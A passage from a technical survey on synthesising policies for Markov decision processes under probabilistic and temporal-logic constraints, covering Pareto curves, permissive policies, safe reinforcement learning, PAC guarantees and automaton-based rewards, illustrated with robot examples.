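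The curve can have too many corners for any algorithm to list in polynomial time. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states in which the curve for two reachability objectives has at least n^(c·log n) corners for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial. But for any ε, an algorithm can approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε, by computing a set of points that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of every achievable point.

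Linear programming becomes slow on large models, and it is impractical for objectives with a step limit. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replace the single large program with a series of ordinary problems that each maximise a weighted sum of the objectives. For the icy road and a bound of 0.15, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Maximising reward alone gives fast driving on both stretches, and minimising risk alone gives slow driving on both. A mixture of these two policies with a risk of 0.15 earns 1.453 points.
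2. The line between these two points gains 11.17 points per unit of risk. The algorithm therefore looks for the policy with the highest reward minus 11.17 times its risk. This is to drive fast and then slowly, which scores −0.2175, while the two earlier policies score −0.2223. Mixing the new policy with fast driving on both stretches raises the reward at a risk of 0.15 to 1.456.
3. The line between the two policies in this mixture gains 11.11 points per unit of risk. No policy scores higher than these two at that price, so 1.456 is the maximum.

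The weights work like the fixed penalties for crashing discussed earlier. With a single penalty, either the best policy lies at a corner of the curve or several policies tie. Trying several penalties and mixing the resulting policies reaches the points between corners.

Forejt and colleagues implemented the method in PRISM and report that it ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times larger. The number of rounds is exponential in the worst case but was usually small in their experiments. Their paper appeared two years before interval iteration, and their value iteration uses the unsound stopping test.

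The policy they construct chooses a deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it to the end. On the icy road, the robot would drive fast on both stretches with probability 0.51, at a risk of 0.19, and would otherwise drive fast and then slowly, at a risk of 0.109. The average risk is 0.15, which meets the bound, but about half of the runs follow a plan that exceeds it.

### When the policy needs memory

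The automaton in the product supplies the memory needed for a single formula. A policy may need more memory when it must satisfy several formulas about infinite runs, each with its own probability. In an example similar to one by Etessami and colleagues, a robot at a charger can drive around the yard and come back, or leave for a remote radio mast and stay there for good. Its owner wants it to visit the charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.5, and the mast infinitely often with probability at least 0.5.

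A memoryless policy cannot meet both requirements. If it leaves the charger with positive probability at each visit, the robot will eventually leave with probability 1, and if that probability is zero, the robot never leaves. A deterministic policy cannot meet them either, because it always leads to the same outcome. The robot can meet both by tossing a coin on the first visit and remembering the result.

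To find such policies, Etessami and colleagues add actions to the product of the MDP and the automata. Wherever the agent could satisfy a certain set of formulas with probability 1 from then on, an extra action commits it to doing so and ends the run in a new target state. The linear program then solves the remaining problem of reaching several targets. Beyond the automata, the policy only has to track which commitment the agent has made and how far the agent has carried it out. The worst-case bound on the running time is the same as for a single LTL formula.

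Memory can also help when the reward is discounted but the risk is not. Suppose the robot drives repeated laps of the same stretch. On each lap it can go fast, for 1 point and a crash probability of 0.1, or slow, for no points and no risk. The discount factor is 0.9 and the risk bound is again 0.15. A memoryless policy that goes fast with any positive probability will eventually crash with probability 1, so the only permitted memoryless policy always goes slow and earns nothing. A robot that counts its laps can go fast on the first, go fast on the second with probability 5/9, and go slow from then on. Its risk is 0.15 and its expected discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, the most that any policy can earn under the bound.

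The gap remains even if the robot can park for good at any time. The best memoryless policy then goes fast with probability 0.64 on each lap and otherwise parks, which earns 1.32. Its risk is also 0.15, but it takes some of that risk on later laps, when a point is worth less.

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger showed in 2006 that memoryless randomised policies are sufficient if the reward and the cost have the same discount factor. A single set of discounted visit counts then determines both. If the discount factors differ, the reward and the cost depend on separate sets of counts, which must come from the same policy.

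### Planning robot missions in LTL

Robotics researchers used these methods to plan missions such as patrols, where the robot must keep returning to certain places. Ding, Smith, Belta and Rus published one of the early methods in 2011 and a journal version in 2014. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as optimising the long-run average cost associated with the states that the robot must visit infinitely often. The method combines the MDP with a deterministic Rabin automaton and solves the resulting problem by dynamic programming. A second line of work, including Ding, Pinto and Surana in 2013 and Lacerda, Parker and Hawes in 2014, optimised a total reward or cost while requiring a high probability of completing a task that takes finitely many steps. Both the total and the probability can be expressed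 with a single set of visit counts.

A long-run average ignores the beginning of a mission. A robot that wastes its first thousand steps and then patrols efficiently has the same average cost as one that patrols efficiently from the start. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore maximise a discounted reward, which gives early steps the most weight. They also require the policy to satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, and assume that such a policy exists.

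Kalagarla and colleagues use an automaton that accepts a run if it takes certain transitions infinitely often. Each time the product of the MDP and the automaton takes one of these transitions, it has a small added probability of moving to a new goal state. A run that keeps taking them reaches the goal with probability 1, so the LTL requirement becomes one of reaching the goal with certainty. One set of undiscounted visit counts expresses this requirement, and a second, discounted set gives the reward. To make both sets describe the same policy, they add a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action and allow at most one "yes" per state. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time to solve.

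They tested the method only in simulation. In their main example, a robot in a nursery repeatedly checks on a baby, returns to its charger, avoids a danger zone and notifies an adult if it has disturbed the baby. On a 5-by-4 grid, the automaton had 57 states and the product had 1,140, and the program took less than ten minutes to solve. On a 10-by-10 grid, the program took 46 seconds to solve when the reward at the baby's location was 10, but 85 minutes when it was 50, although the number of variables and constraints was the same.

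The yes-or-no variables also restrict the search to policies that always take the same action in the same state of the product. This can exclude much better policies. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step in a yard and nothing for each step at the charger next door, and that it must visit the charger infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only such policy that meets this requirement alternates between the two places and earns about 5.3 points. A robot that first waits 50 steps in the yard and then alternates earns more than 9.9. Waiting longer always earns slightly more, so without the restriction the problem has no optimal policy.

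### Nested PCTL requirements

The methods so far bound the probability of each of one or more LTL formulas from the initial state. PCTL also allows one probability bound inside another, which makes finding a policy much harder than checking a formula. Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) explain in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* that a model checker may consider a different policy for each probability operator in the formula, while synthesis has to find one policy that satisfies all of them together.

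Under the earlier requirement P≥0.9 [ F P≤0.01 [ F crash ] ] for the robot on the original road, s1 satisfies the inner part if and only if the robot drives fast there with probability at most 0.1. The linear program needs a fixed set of target states, but here that set depends on the policy. If the policy depends on history, the same state may satisfy the inner part after one history and violate it after another.

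The difficulty of deciding whether a suitable policy exists depends on which policies are allowed:

| Policies allowed | Synthesis for PCTL |
|---|---|
| Memoryless and deterministic | NP-complete |
| Memoryless and randomised | Solvable in exponential time |
| History-dependent and deterministic | Undecidable |
| History-dependent and randomised | Sources disagree |

Baier and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result in 2004. A proposed memoryless deterministic policy can be checked in polynomial time by fixing it and running PCTL model checking on the resulting Markov chain. Finding the policy is harder, because every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. With 50 states and two actions in each, there are more than 10¹⁵ candidate policies.

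Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2006 that the problem is undecidable for history-dependent deterministic policies, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every MDP and every formula. The problem is Σ¹₁-complete, so even a machine that could decide whether any given program halts could not solve it.

Bordais and colleagues also describe the problem as highly undecidable for randomised history-dependent policies. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) call it undecidable in the introduction to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, but list it as unknown in their table of results and argue that the existing proofs apply only to slightly more expressive logics.

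One way around these results is to limit the policy's memory in advance. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2017) does this for PCTL\*, an extension of PCTL that allows whole LTL formulas inside the probability operator. Its algorithm turns the requirement into a system of equations and inequalities whose solutions are the suitable policies. The system may be nonlinear, so linear programming cannot always solve it.

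Another option is to restrict the formulas. Bordais and colleagues study requirements that must hold at every step of a run but concern only a fixed number of future steps, such as "from every point on, the robot reaches a charger within five steps with probability at least 0.95". For deterministic policies with unlimited memory, they give an algorithm that runs in doubly exponential time. If the policy may also randomise, the problem is undecidable for their logic, which can compare the probabilities of different events.

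Ohlmann and colleagues allow nested safety requirements without a step limit. For example, a formula can require that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot stays forever in states from which its risk of a crash is at most 0.01. Their form of value iteration finds a policy whenever some policy could satisfy the formula with all its probability bounds made slightly stricter. The problem is far easier without nesting. If the formula only lists bad events and bounds the probability that each one ever happens, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

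## Safe exploration when only the costs are unknown, 2014 to 2016

Linear programming needs the rewards in advance. If nobody knows how much fuel a robot burns on each kind of floor, the robot has to drive there to find out, while keeping its risk within the bound. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) presents what they believe to be the first method for this problem. They assume that the transition model is known and that each action has a fixed cost in each state, which the agent learns only by taking the action. Their method first computes a set of actions that keeps the agent within the risk bound however it chooses among them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the lowest-cost policy that uses only those actions.

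### Permissive policies

A permissive policy gives each state a non-empty set of allowed actions instead of a single action. An ordinary policy complies with it by choosing only allowed actions, and the permissive policy is safe if every compliant policy meets the risk bound. To check this, a model checker deletes the forbidden actions from the MDP and computes the highest risk in the remaining MDP. Some deterministic memoryless policy achieves that highest risk, so the bound also holds for a learning agent whose choices change over time.

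In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), an extended version of a 2014 conference paper, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues showed how to compute permissive policies for MDPs and for games against an opponent. They wanted controllers that still work when an action becomes unavailable at run time, and were not concerned with learning. In one example, an Android app for stock prices always has at least two data sources to choose from while its expected response time stays within a limit.

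The designer assigns a penalty to each action that the permissive policy might forbid, and the program searches for the safe permissive policy with the lowest total penalty. Static penalties add up over all states. Dynamic penalties also depend on how likely the agent is to reach the state where the action is forbidden. The problem is NP-hard with either kind, so Dräger and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming. On a model of a stock-market investor with 21,593 states, finding a single policy took 2.2 seconds, while finding the best permissive policy took 209 seconds with the faster of two solvers.

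### Learning within a permissive policy

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, combined permissive policies with learning, but in a setting without probabilities. Their robot takes turns with a second robot on a grid and has to satisfy an LTL formula whatever the other robot does. A program computes a permissive policy that guarantees this. The robot then learns an unknown reward with a variant of Q-learning that assumes the other robot always makes the worst move for the learner.

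For a safety formula, one permissive policy contains every policy that guarantees the formula, so limiting the robot to this permissive policy does not reduce the reward it can collect while satisfying the formula. When the robot only had to avoid collisions on a 10-by-10 grid, computing this policy took 300 seconds and learning took another 772.

Liveness formulas generally have no such permissive policy. On a 3-by-3 grid, Wen and colleagues also required the robot to return repeatedly to one of two corners. The robot learned to earn a discounted reward of 5.7 within a memoryless permissive policy, against an upper bound of 10. They then replaced the liveness requirement with a deadline for each return, which makes it a safety formula. The reward rose from 8.1 with the shortest deadline to 9.9 with the longest, but the learning time rose from 10 to 276 seconds.

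### Why a union of safe policies can be unsafe

In a game without probabilities, a program can judge each action separately under a safety formula. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid a violation forever afterwards, and allowing a safe action in one state never makes an action in another state unsafe. With a risk bound above 0, the choices in all states share the allowed risk, so allowing a risky action in one state can rule out a risky action in another. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) reports a similar difference for a compact kind of permissive policy that also covers liveness. The approach also works in random environments if the formula must hold with probability 1, but extending it to other probability bounds is not straightforward.

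Junges and colleagues illustrate the problem with an MDP in which the agent has two actions in each of two states. Three of the four deterministic policies meet a risk bound of 0.3. Together, these three use all four actions, so a permissive policy that contains them must allow every action. It then also contains the fourth policy, which has a risk of 0.36.

The same thing happens to the robot on the original road. Under a bound of 0.15, it may drive fast on s0 or on s1, but not on both. The program must therefore select one of two permissive policies. One allows both speeds on s0 and only slow driving on s1, and the other does the reverse. The highest risk under each is 0.1, and neither contains all three safe policies.

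Memory would remove the conflict, because the robot could then be allowed to drive fast on s1 only if it had driven slowly on s0. Junges and colleagues mention this possibility but keep to memoryless policies for practical reasons. The history-dependent shields of 2025 and 2026 use this idea.

### Conflict sets

One way to describe the safe deterministic policies exactly is to list the combinations of choices that no safe policy can contain. Junges and colleagues call such a combination a conflict set, and call it minimal if removing any choice from it resolves the conflict. The robot's only minimal conflict set consists of driving fast on s0 and driving fast on s1.

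The list of minimal conflict sets can become very long. Suppose a road has 20 stretches, driving fast causes a crash with probability 0.01 on each, driving slowly is safe, and the bound on the total crash probability is 0.09. Driving fast on nine stretches has a risk of 0.086, and on ten a risk of 0.096, so each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten stretches is a minimal conflict set. With 40 stretches and a bound of 0.18, the robot can drive fast on at most 19, and there are about 138 billion minimal conflict sets. Junges and colleagues use a similar chain of n states to prove that there can be at least 2^(n/2) such sets.

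They conclude that an exact representation of all safe policies is probably not feasible, but their proof only covers lists of conflict sets. On the road with 20 stretches, the rule "drive fast on at most nine" describes all the safe deterministic policies. Such a short rule is unlikely to exist in a model where every choice carries a different risk.

### The constraints given to the solver

Instead of describing all safe policies at once, the program looks for one safe permissive policy at a time. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false and numerical variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. For each state s and action a, the variable y(s, a) is true if the permissive policy allows a in s. The number p(s) is an upper bound on the risk from s under any compliant policy. The solver has to satisfy four conditions:

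1. In the initial state, p is at most the risk bound.
2. In every state, y(s, a) is true for at least one action.
3. In every bad state, p(s) = 1.
4. Whenever y(s, a) is true, p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′), where the sum runs over the next states s′.

If the robot may use both speeds on s0 but must drive slowly on s1, the solver can set p(s1) = 0 and p(s0) = 0.1, which is below 0.15. If the robot may drive fast on both stretches, the fourth condition forces p(s1) to be at least 0.1 and p(s0) to be at least 0.19, which violates the first condition. Every safe deterministic permissive policy satisfies all four conditions when p is set to the highest risk the policy allows.

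A permissive policy that allows only one action per state satisfies these conditions if it is safe, so the prototype keeps adding allowed actions until it cannot add any more. The result depends on the order in which it adds them, because a robot that is first allowed to drive fast on s0 can no longer be allowed to do so on s1. Mixed-integer programming could maximise the number of allowed actions directly, but Junges and colleagues wanted a solver that can take in new conditions without starting again.

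### The loop

Before the robot starts, the program knows a lower limit on the cost of every action and uses it as a provisional cost. It then repeats four steps:

1. The solver finds a safe permissive policy that does not contain any of the policies excluded so far.
2. The robot explores with Q-learning, using only allowed actions. The learning starts from overly optimistic estimates, so that untried actions look attractive. This step reveals the actual costs and yields the cheapest compliant policy.
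3. The program computes the lowest expected cost of any policy in the original MDP, ignoring safety. It uses actual costs where the robot has discovered them and the lower limits elsewhere, so no safe policy can cost less than the result.
4. The search stops if the best policy so far meets a cost target set by the owner, or if its cost equals the lower bound from step 3. Otherwise, the program excludes the policy found in step 2 by adding a condition that at least one of its choices must be forbidden.

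Suppose that driving fast uses 3 units of energy on s0 and 2 on s1, and driving slowly uses 5 on s0 and 6 on s1. A run's cost is the energy used until the robot arrives or crashes. At first, the program has only a lower bound of 1 unit on the energy each action uses. The owner has set a risk bound of 0.15 but no cost target.

| Round | Allowed on s0 | Allowed on s1 | Cheapest policy found | Expected cost | Lower bound |
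|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast, slow | slow | fast, then slow | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | slow | fast, slow | slow, then fast | 7 | 4.8 |

In the third round, the only policy left is to drive slowly on both stretches. Its cost, 11, is already known, so the robot does not have to try it. Once this policy is excluded, the solver finds no others, and the search ends with a cost of 7.

The method is sound because the robot only follows policies that comply with a safe permissive policy. It is complete because every safe deterministic policy is also a permissive policy with one action per state, so the solver can return it until the program excludes it. The search ends because each round excludes at least one of finitely many policies.

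In the worst case, though, the program has to go through every safe policy, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. The stopping test can easily fail. In the example, driving fast on both stretches costs 4.8 but is unsafe. The lower bound can never rise above 4.8, so it never reaches 7, the cost of the best policy the program can find. The same happens whenever some unsafe policy costs less than every safe one, which is when the owner most needs a risk bound. The search then continues until the cost meets a target, the gap is small enough for the owner, or no policies are left.

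The final policy is also optimal only among deterministic memoryless policies. If the robot drove fast on s0 with probability 5/9 and always fast on s1, its risk would be exactly 0.15 and its expected cost about 5.8. Junges and colleagues acknowledge that randomised policies can have lower expected cost and suggest letting the solver choose among a fixed number of probability distributions in each state, but their prototype does not do this. The restriction to memoryless policies can also worsen the result. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) shows this for a related problem, in which the agent has to reach a target while keeping its risk under a bound. There, a time-dependent policy can have a probability of reaching the target that is almost 1 higher than that of any memoryless policy that meets the bound.

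### Three case studies

Junges and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems. In the first, a robot crosses a grid using as little fuel as possible while a janitor wanders at random, and the bad event is a collision. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill must follow a straight line without straying too far, and it is more likely to stray at higher speeds. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not travel too far without contacting its controller over two unreliable channels. Communicating uses much more energy than moving.

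The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the cost after the first round and the last reported round. The times are cumulative and cover only the computation of the permissive policies, because learning took negligible time.

| Case study | States | Risk bound | Lowest safe cost | After round 1 | After the last reported round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 (813 s) | 84 to 88.6 (round 2, 2,578 s) |
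| Line following, small | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 715.4 to 717.1 (41 s) | 715.9 to 716.5 (round 13, 306 s) |
| Line following, large | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 964.8 to 968.2 (304 s) | 965.6 to 966.7 (round 8, 738 s) |
| Explorer, small | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 0.3 to 113.3 (5 s) | 0.3 to 57.3 (round 3, 105 s) |
| Explorer, large | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 0.42 to 163.1 (15 s) | 0.42 to 78.2 (round 7, 1,319 s) |

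The janitor robot found the best safe policy in the first round, but the program could not prove that the policy was the best. The second round took another half hour and changed neither bound. For line following, the gap between the bounds was below 0.5% from the start.

Results for the explorer were much worse. Its lowest-cost policy is never to communicate, which uses hardly any energy but is unsafe. The lower bound therefore stayed close to 0 and gave almost no information about the cost of a safe policy. The upper bound fell, but after seven rounds on the larger grid it was still 7% above the optimum. Junges and colleagues suggest computing the lower bound with multi-objective model checking, which takes the risk bound into account. In the robot example, this would raise the lower bound from 4.8 to 5.8, the cost of the best randomised policy. That is below 7, so the program still could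 not prove that its deterministic policy was the best.

All of these models are small, with fewer than 1,500 states, and even so the solver sometimes needed many minutes for a single round.

### Counting allowed actions

The experiments also revealed a problem with measuring permissiveness by the number of allowed actions. If the agent can never reach a state, every action there can be allowed without raising the risk. A solver that maximises the count can therefore increase it by making large parts of the model unreachable.

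For example, a robot at a junction can turn right, which leads directly to the depot, or left, which leads onto ten stretches. It can drive each stretch fast or slowly, and driving fast causes a crash with probability 0.1. The bound on the probability of a crash is 0.15. If the robot may turn left, it can be allowed to drive fast on only one stretch, so the permissive policy allows 13 of the 22 actions. If it may not turn left, all 20 actions on the ten stretches, which it never reaches, count as allowed, for a total of 21. The second permissive policy has the higher count but leaves the robot no choice.

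Dynamic penalties would not help in this example. With a penalty of 1 per forbidden action, forbidding the left turn incurs a penalty of 1, while allowing it incurs 9, because a robot that turns left can encounter all nine restrictions. The designer would have to give the left turn a penalty above 9. Junges and colleagues recommend counting only reachable states, but their attempts to steer the solver towards keeping states reachable slowed it down drastically. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, still maximise the count over all states, but they report permissiveness only over reachable states in which the agent has a choice.

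### When the transition model is wrong

The safety of every training run depends on the transition model. If the robot crashes more often than the model predicts, the program does not detect this, because it updates only the costs. Junges and colleagues leave unknown transition probabilities to future work.

Huynh and colleagues address part of this problem by giving each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. Their permissive policies must meet the bound for every combination of probabilities within these limits. If the bound is 0.15 and the engineer knows only that the crash probability of driving fast lies between 0.04 and 0.16, the robot has to drive slowly on both stretches. With limits of 0.08 and 0.12, it may drive fast on one of them. Their mixed-integer programs handle models with hundreds of thousands of states. The guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie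 within the limits.

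## Learning policies for formulas when the transitions are unknown, from 2014

Junges and colleagues let the robot learn how much energy it used by driving, but they gave it the crash probabilities in advance. From 2014, other researchers stopped assuming that such probabilities were known. In their work, the agent knows the formula and can see which simple statements, such as "crash" or "depot", are true in its current state, but it has to learn from experience where its actions lead. Model-based methods estimate the transition probabilities and apply model checking to the estimate. Model-free methods convert the formula into a reward and use an algorithm such as Q-learning to learn a policy from it. Both look for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, which is a simpler goal than the constrained problem because there is no separate reward to maximize.

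### Probably approximately correct

A finite number of trials gives only an estimate of a probability, and an unlucky series can make that estimate far off. A probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm allows for both problems. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops after finitely many samples with an answer within ε of the true value. With δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty learning runs may fail, and the output does not show whether an answer is wrong.

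Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows what this costs. If the robot drives fast n times, the true crash probability exceeds the observed frequency by more than

c = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at most δ. After 1,000 fast drives and 100 crashes, the robot can conclude with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 0.139. Reducing c to 0.01 takes about 15,000 drives and therefore about 1,500 crashes. The PAC guarantee limits the error of the final answer, not the number of crashes along the way.

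Learning a policy for a formula without a time limit requires a further assumption. Suppose no truck has hit the parked robot in 1,000 steps. The probability of a hit could still be 0.0001 per step, in which case a truck will eventually hit a robot that parks forever. Taking more samples leaves the same problem for smaller probabilities, so the algorithm needs some information about the MDP in advance.

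### Exploring until every state is known

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) assumes that the agent knows the states, the statements true in each, and a horizon T. T must be long enough that the optimal policy's probability of reaching an accepting end component within T steps is within ε of its probability of ever reaching one. The agent does not need to know which transitions are possible.

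Every state starts as "unknown" and becomes "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough. The algorithm merges all unknown states into one and treats reaching it as a success. It then computes the best T-step policy for this simplified model and follows it. This policy is either close to optimal or has a good chance of reaching an unknown state, where the agent learns something new. When every state is known, the algorithm computes the final policy.

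The proof requires each estimated transition probability to be within ε/(NT) of the true value, where N is the number of states. The errors for up to N next states then add up to at most ε/T per step, and at most ε over T steps. Comparing the best policy in the estimated model with the true optimum doubles this error, and cutting off the run after T steps adds another ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is therefore within 3ε of the optimum. The number of steps is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The size of the automaton affects this number only through T, because all copies of a state in the product share the same transition probabilities.

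In an example with eight states, the highest probability of visiting a certain state infinitely often was 0.22445. For a total error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps with the optimal policy. For an error of 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps with a policy that achieves a probability of 0.22. In another example, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain had to visit three regions repeatedly and avoid unsafe cells. The algorithm found the optimal policy in 155,089 steps.

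The step counts in the first example are suspiciously low. They grow in proportion to 1/ε, but by Hoeffding's inequality the number of samples should grow in proportion to 1/ε². The likely reason is that the test for a known state compares the permitted error with the variance of the estimate instead of its standard deviation. In the eight-state example, the proof requires an error of at most 0.000028 per transition. For a transition with probability 0.5, a 95% confidence interval that narrow requires about 1.2 billion samples. The policies were good, but the experiment did not collect enough data for the guarantee to apply.

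The horizon T is also hard to choose. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) object that computing T is at least as hard as computing the answer, and that T can be exponential in the size of the MDP.

### Knowing only the smallest probability

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, replace the horizon with a number p_min that no positive transition probability in the MDP falls below. They also assume upper limits on the number of states and on the number of actions per state. For each state and action, their algorithm keeps an upper bound U and a lower bound L on the probability of reaching a target. The agent always takes an action with the highest U. After m tries of an action, the algorithm averages the bounds of the next states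 it has seen and uses the averages, with a safety margin, to tighten U and L. In an MDP without end components other than the final states, the required number is

m = ln( 6|S||A| (1 + |S||A|/ε̄) / δ ) / (2ε̄²),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε̄ is the permitted error of each average.

End components keep the upper bounds too high, as they do in interval iteration. This algorithm has no graph to search for end components, so it infers them from long runs that keep repeating the same states and actions, then merges them. The method also handles LTL by using accepting end components of the product as targets.

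The algorithm has the PAC property, but it is too slow to run in practice. Small errors can build up from state to state, so ε̄ has to be far smaller than ε, and m grows with 1/ε̄². Ashok and colleagues calculated that a toy model with a single fifty-fifty branch needs more than a billion steps before the first update. Brázdil and colleagues tested only a variant of their method that is given the transition probabilities.

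Ashok and colleagues made the approach practical by storing how often each action led to each next state. Their algorithm subtracts a margin c from each observed frequency to get a cautious lower estimate of the transition probability. These estimates add up to less than 1, so the algorithm counts the missing probability as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.

For example, the robot at the junction reaches the depot with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in a ditch. If 90 of 100 trips reached the depot and each estimate is allowed to fail with probability 0.01, then c is 0.152. The lower estimates are 0.748 for the depot and 0 for the ditch, so the probability of reaching the depot lies between 0.748 and 1. After 10,000 trips with the same proportions, it lies between 0.885 and 0.915.

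The algorithm uses p_min to decide when a loop has no exit. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing an exit in 459 tries of an action is below 0.01. If p_min is set too high, the algorithm can wrongly conclude that there is no exit. Suppose the engineer enters 0.01, but a truck hits the parked robot with probability 0.0001 per step. With probability 0.95, no truck comes in 459 steps, and the algorithm concludes that the robot can park forever without risk, even though a truck will eventually hit it with probability 1.

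The algorithm can stop at any time and return an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. But this guarantee does not limit the interval's width, so the interval may be the useless range from 0 to 1. Ashok and colleagues prove that some simulation schedule achieves any chosen width, but they call the number of simulations it needs infeasibly large.

They ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, five of them games with an opponent. One version was given only p_min, and the other was also given the number of next states for each action. The table shows the widths for four protocol models.

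| Model | States | Width with p_min only | Width with number of next states | Steps before first update, Brázdil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.00945 | 10³³⁸ |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.0586 | 0.00007 | 10⁵⁹⁹⁸ |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.2851 | 0.00127 | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.0057 | 10¹²⁹⁴³⁰ |

With p_min alone, the width fell below 0.1 on six of the 16 problems and stayed at 1 on five. With the number of next states, it fell below 0.01 on 15. This number lets the algorithm detect when it has observed every possible outcome of an action, which therefore helps far more than an extra half hour of simulation would. An engineer can often supply this number without knowing any probabilities.

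### From a Rabin automaton to a reward

A model-free agent also works in the product of the MDP and an automaton, but it doesn't have to build the product in advance. At each step it reads which statements are true in its current state, updates the automaton, and treats the pair of MDP and automaton states as its own state. For "reach the depot without a crash", Q-learning needs only a reward of 1 on arrival. A formula such as G F charger is never complete, so the reward has to come from the automaton's acceptance condition.

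Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derive a reward from a deterministic Rabin automaton. For a given Rabin pair, the agent receives a negative reward in states that it may visit only finitely often and a positive reward in states that it must visit infinitely often. They prove that their method finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if one exists. When no such policy exists, they offer only a traffic-control case study, in which the learned policies looked reasonable.

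Hahn, Perez and colleagues showed in 2019 that this guarantee does not hold in general. According to the summary of their finding in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the reward can lead to the wrong policy if the automaton has several Rabin pairs or the product contains non-accepting end components.

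A small example shows how a non-accepting end component can mislead the agent. A robot must visit a charger infinitely often and earns 1 point per visit. It can choose between two routes:

- The long route is a loop that passes a charger on every tenth step, so the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1.
- The shortcut leads to a charger where the robot can stay forever, but with probability 0.5 the robot falls into a ditch on the way and never gets out.

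With a discount factor of 0.99, the long route earns about 9.5 points and the shortcut 49.5 on average. Q-learning therefore learns to take the shortcut, which satisfies the formula in only half of runs. No other discount factor helps, because the long route never earns more than a fifth of what the shortcut earns. The formula requires only that the robot never stop visiting a charger, but the reward depends on how often it visits.

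### Limit-deterministic automata

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, so it needs no list of pairs. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express F G depot, "eventually stay at the depot forever", so some nondeterminism is needed. A limit-deterministic automaton has two parts, the second of which is deterministic, contains all the accepting states and has no transitions back to the first. In the paper's construction, the first part is also deterministic, except that the automaton may jump from it to the second part without reading any input.

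An automaton with three states is enough for F G depot. It starts in q0 and can stay there whatever happens. At any time it may jump to q1, the only accepting state. It remains in q1 as long as the robot is at the depot and otherwise moves to q2, which it never leaves.

In the product, the jump is an extra action by which the agent declares that the robot will stay at the depot from now on. After the jump, every step in q1 earns a reward. If the agent jumps while the robot is still on the road, the automaton goes to q2 and the rest of the run earns nothing. The agent also earns nothing if it never jumps. Q-learning can thus learn a policy that drives to the depot, jumps and stays there. Letting the agent choose when to jump does no harm, because it can wait until the robot is somewhere it can remain.

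Some formulas require visits to several sets of states. For example, G F A and G F B requires the robot to visit regions A and B again and again. Hasanbeig and colleagues give a reward for each set only once per round. After visiting A, the robot gets no further reward for A until it has visited B, which starts a new round. For this task on a 5-by-5 grid with a forbidden region, their automaton has three states and the product has 75, while the Rabin automaton of Sadigh and colleagues has six states and its product has 150. Learning on the smaller product gave the same paths after 50 iterations instead of 600, although this is a single small example.

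The algorithm is called LCRL, after the paper's title. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested it on two 40-by-40 grids where a robot moves as intended with probability 0.85 and otherwise slips to a random neighbouring cell or stays put. LCRL learned to reach a target and avoid unsafe areas in 200 episodes with 400,000 iterations. In a small version of Pacman, the agent had to collect two pieces of food while ghosts chased it 90% of the time. After almost 20,000 episodes, LCRL had a stable winning policy that needed about 25 steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward only for winning found no stable policy.

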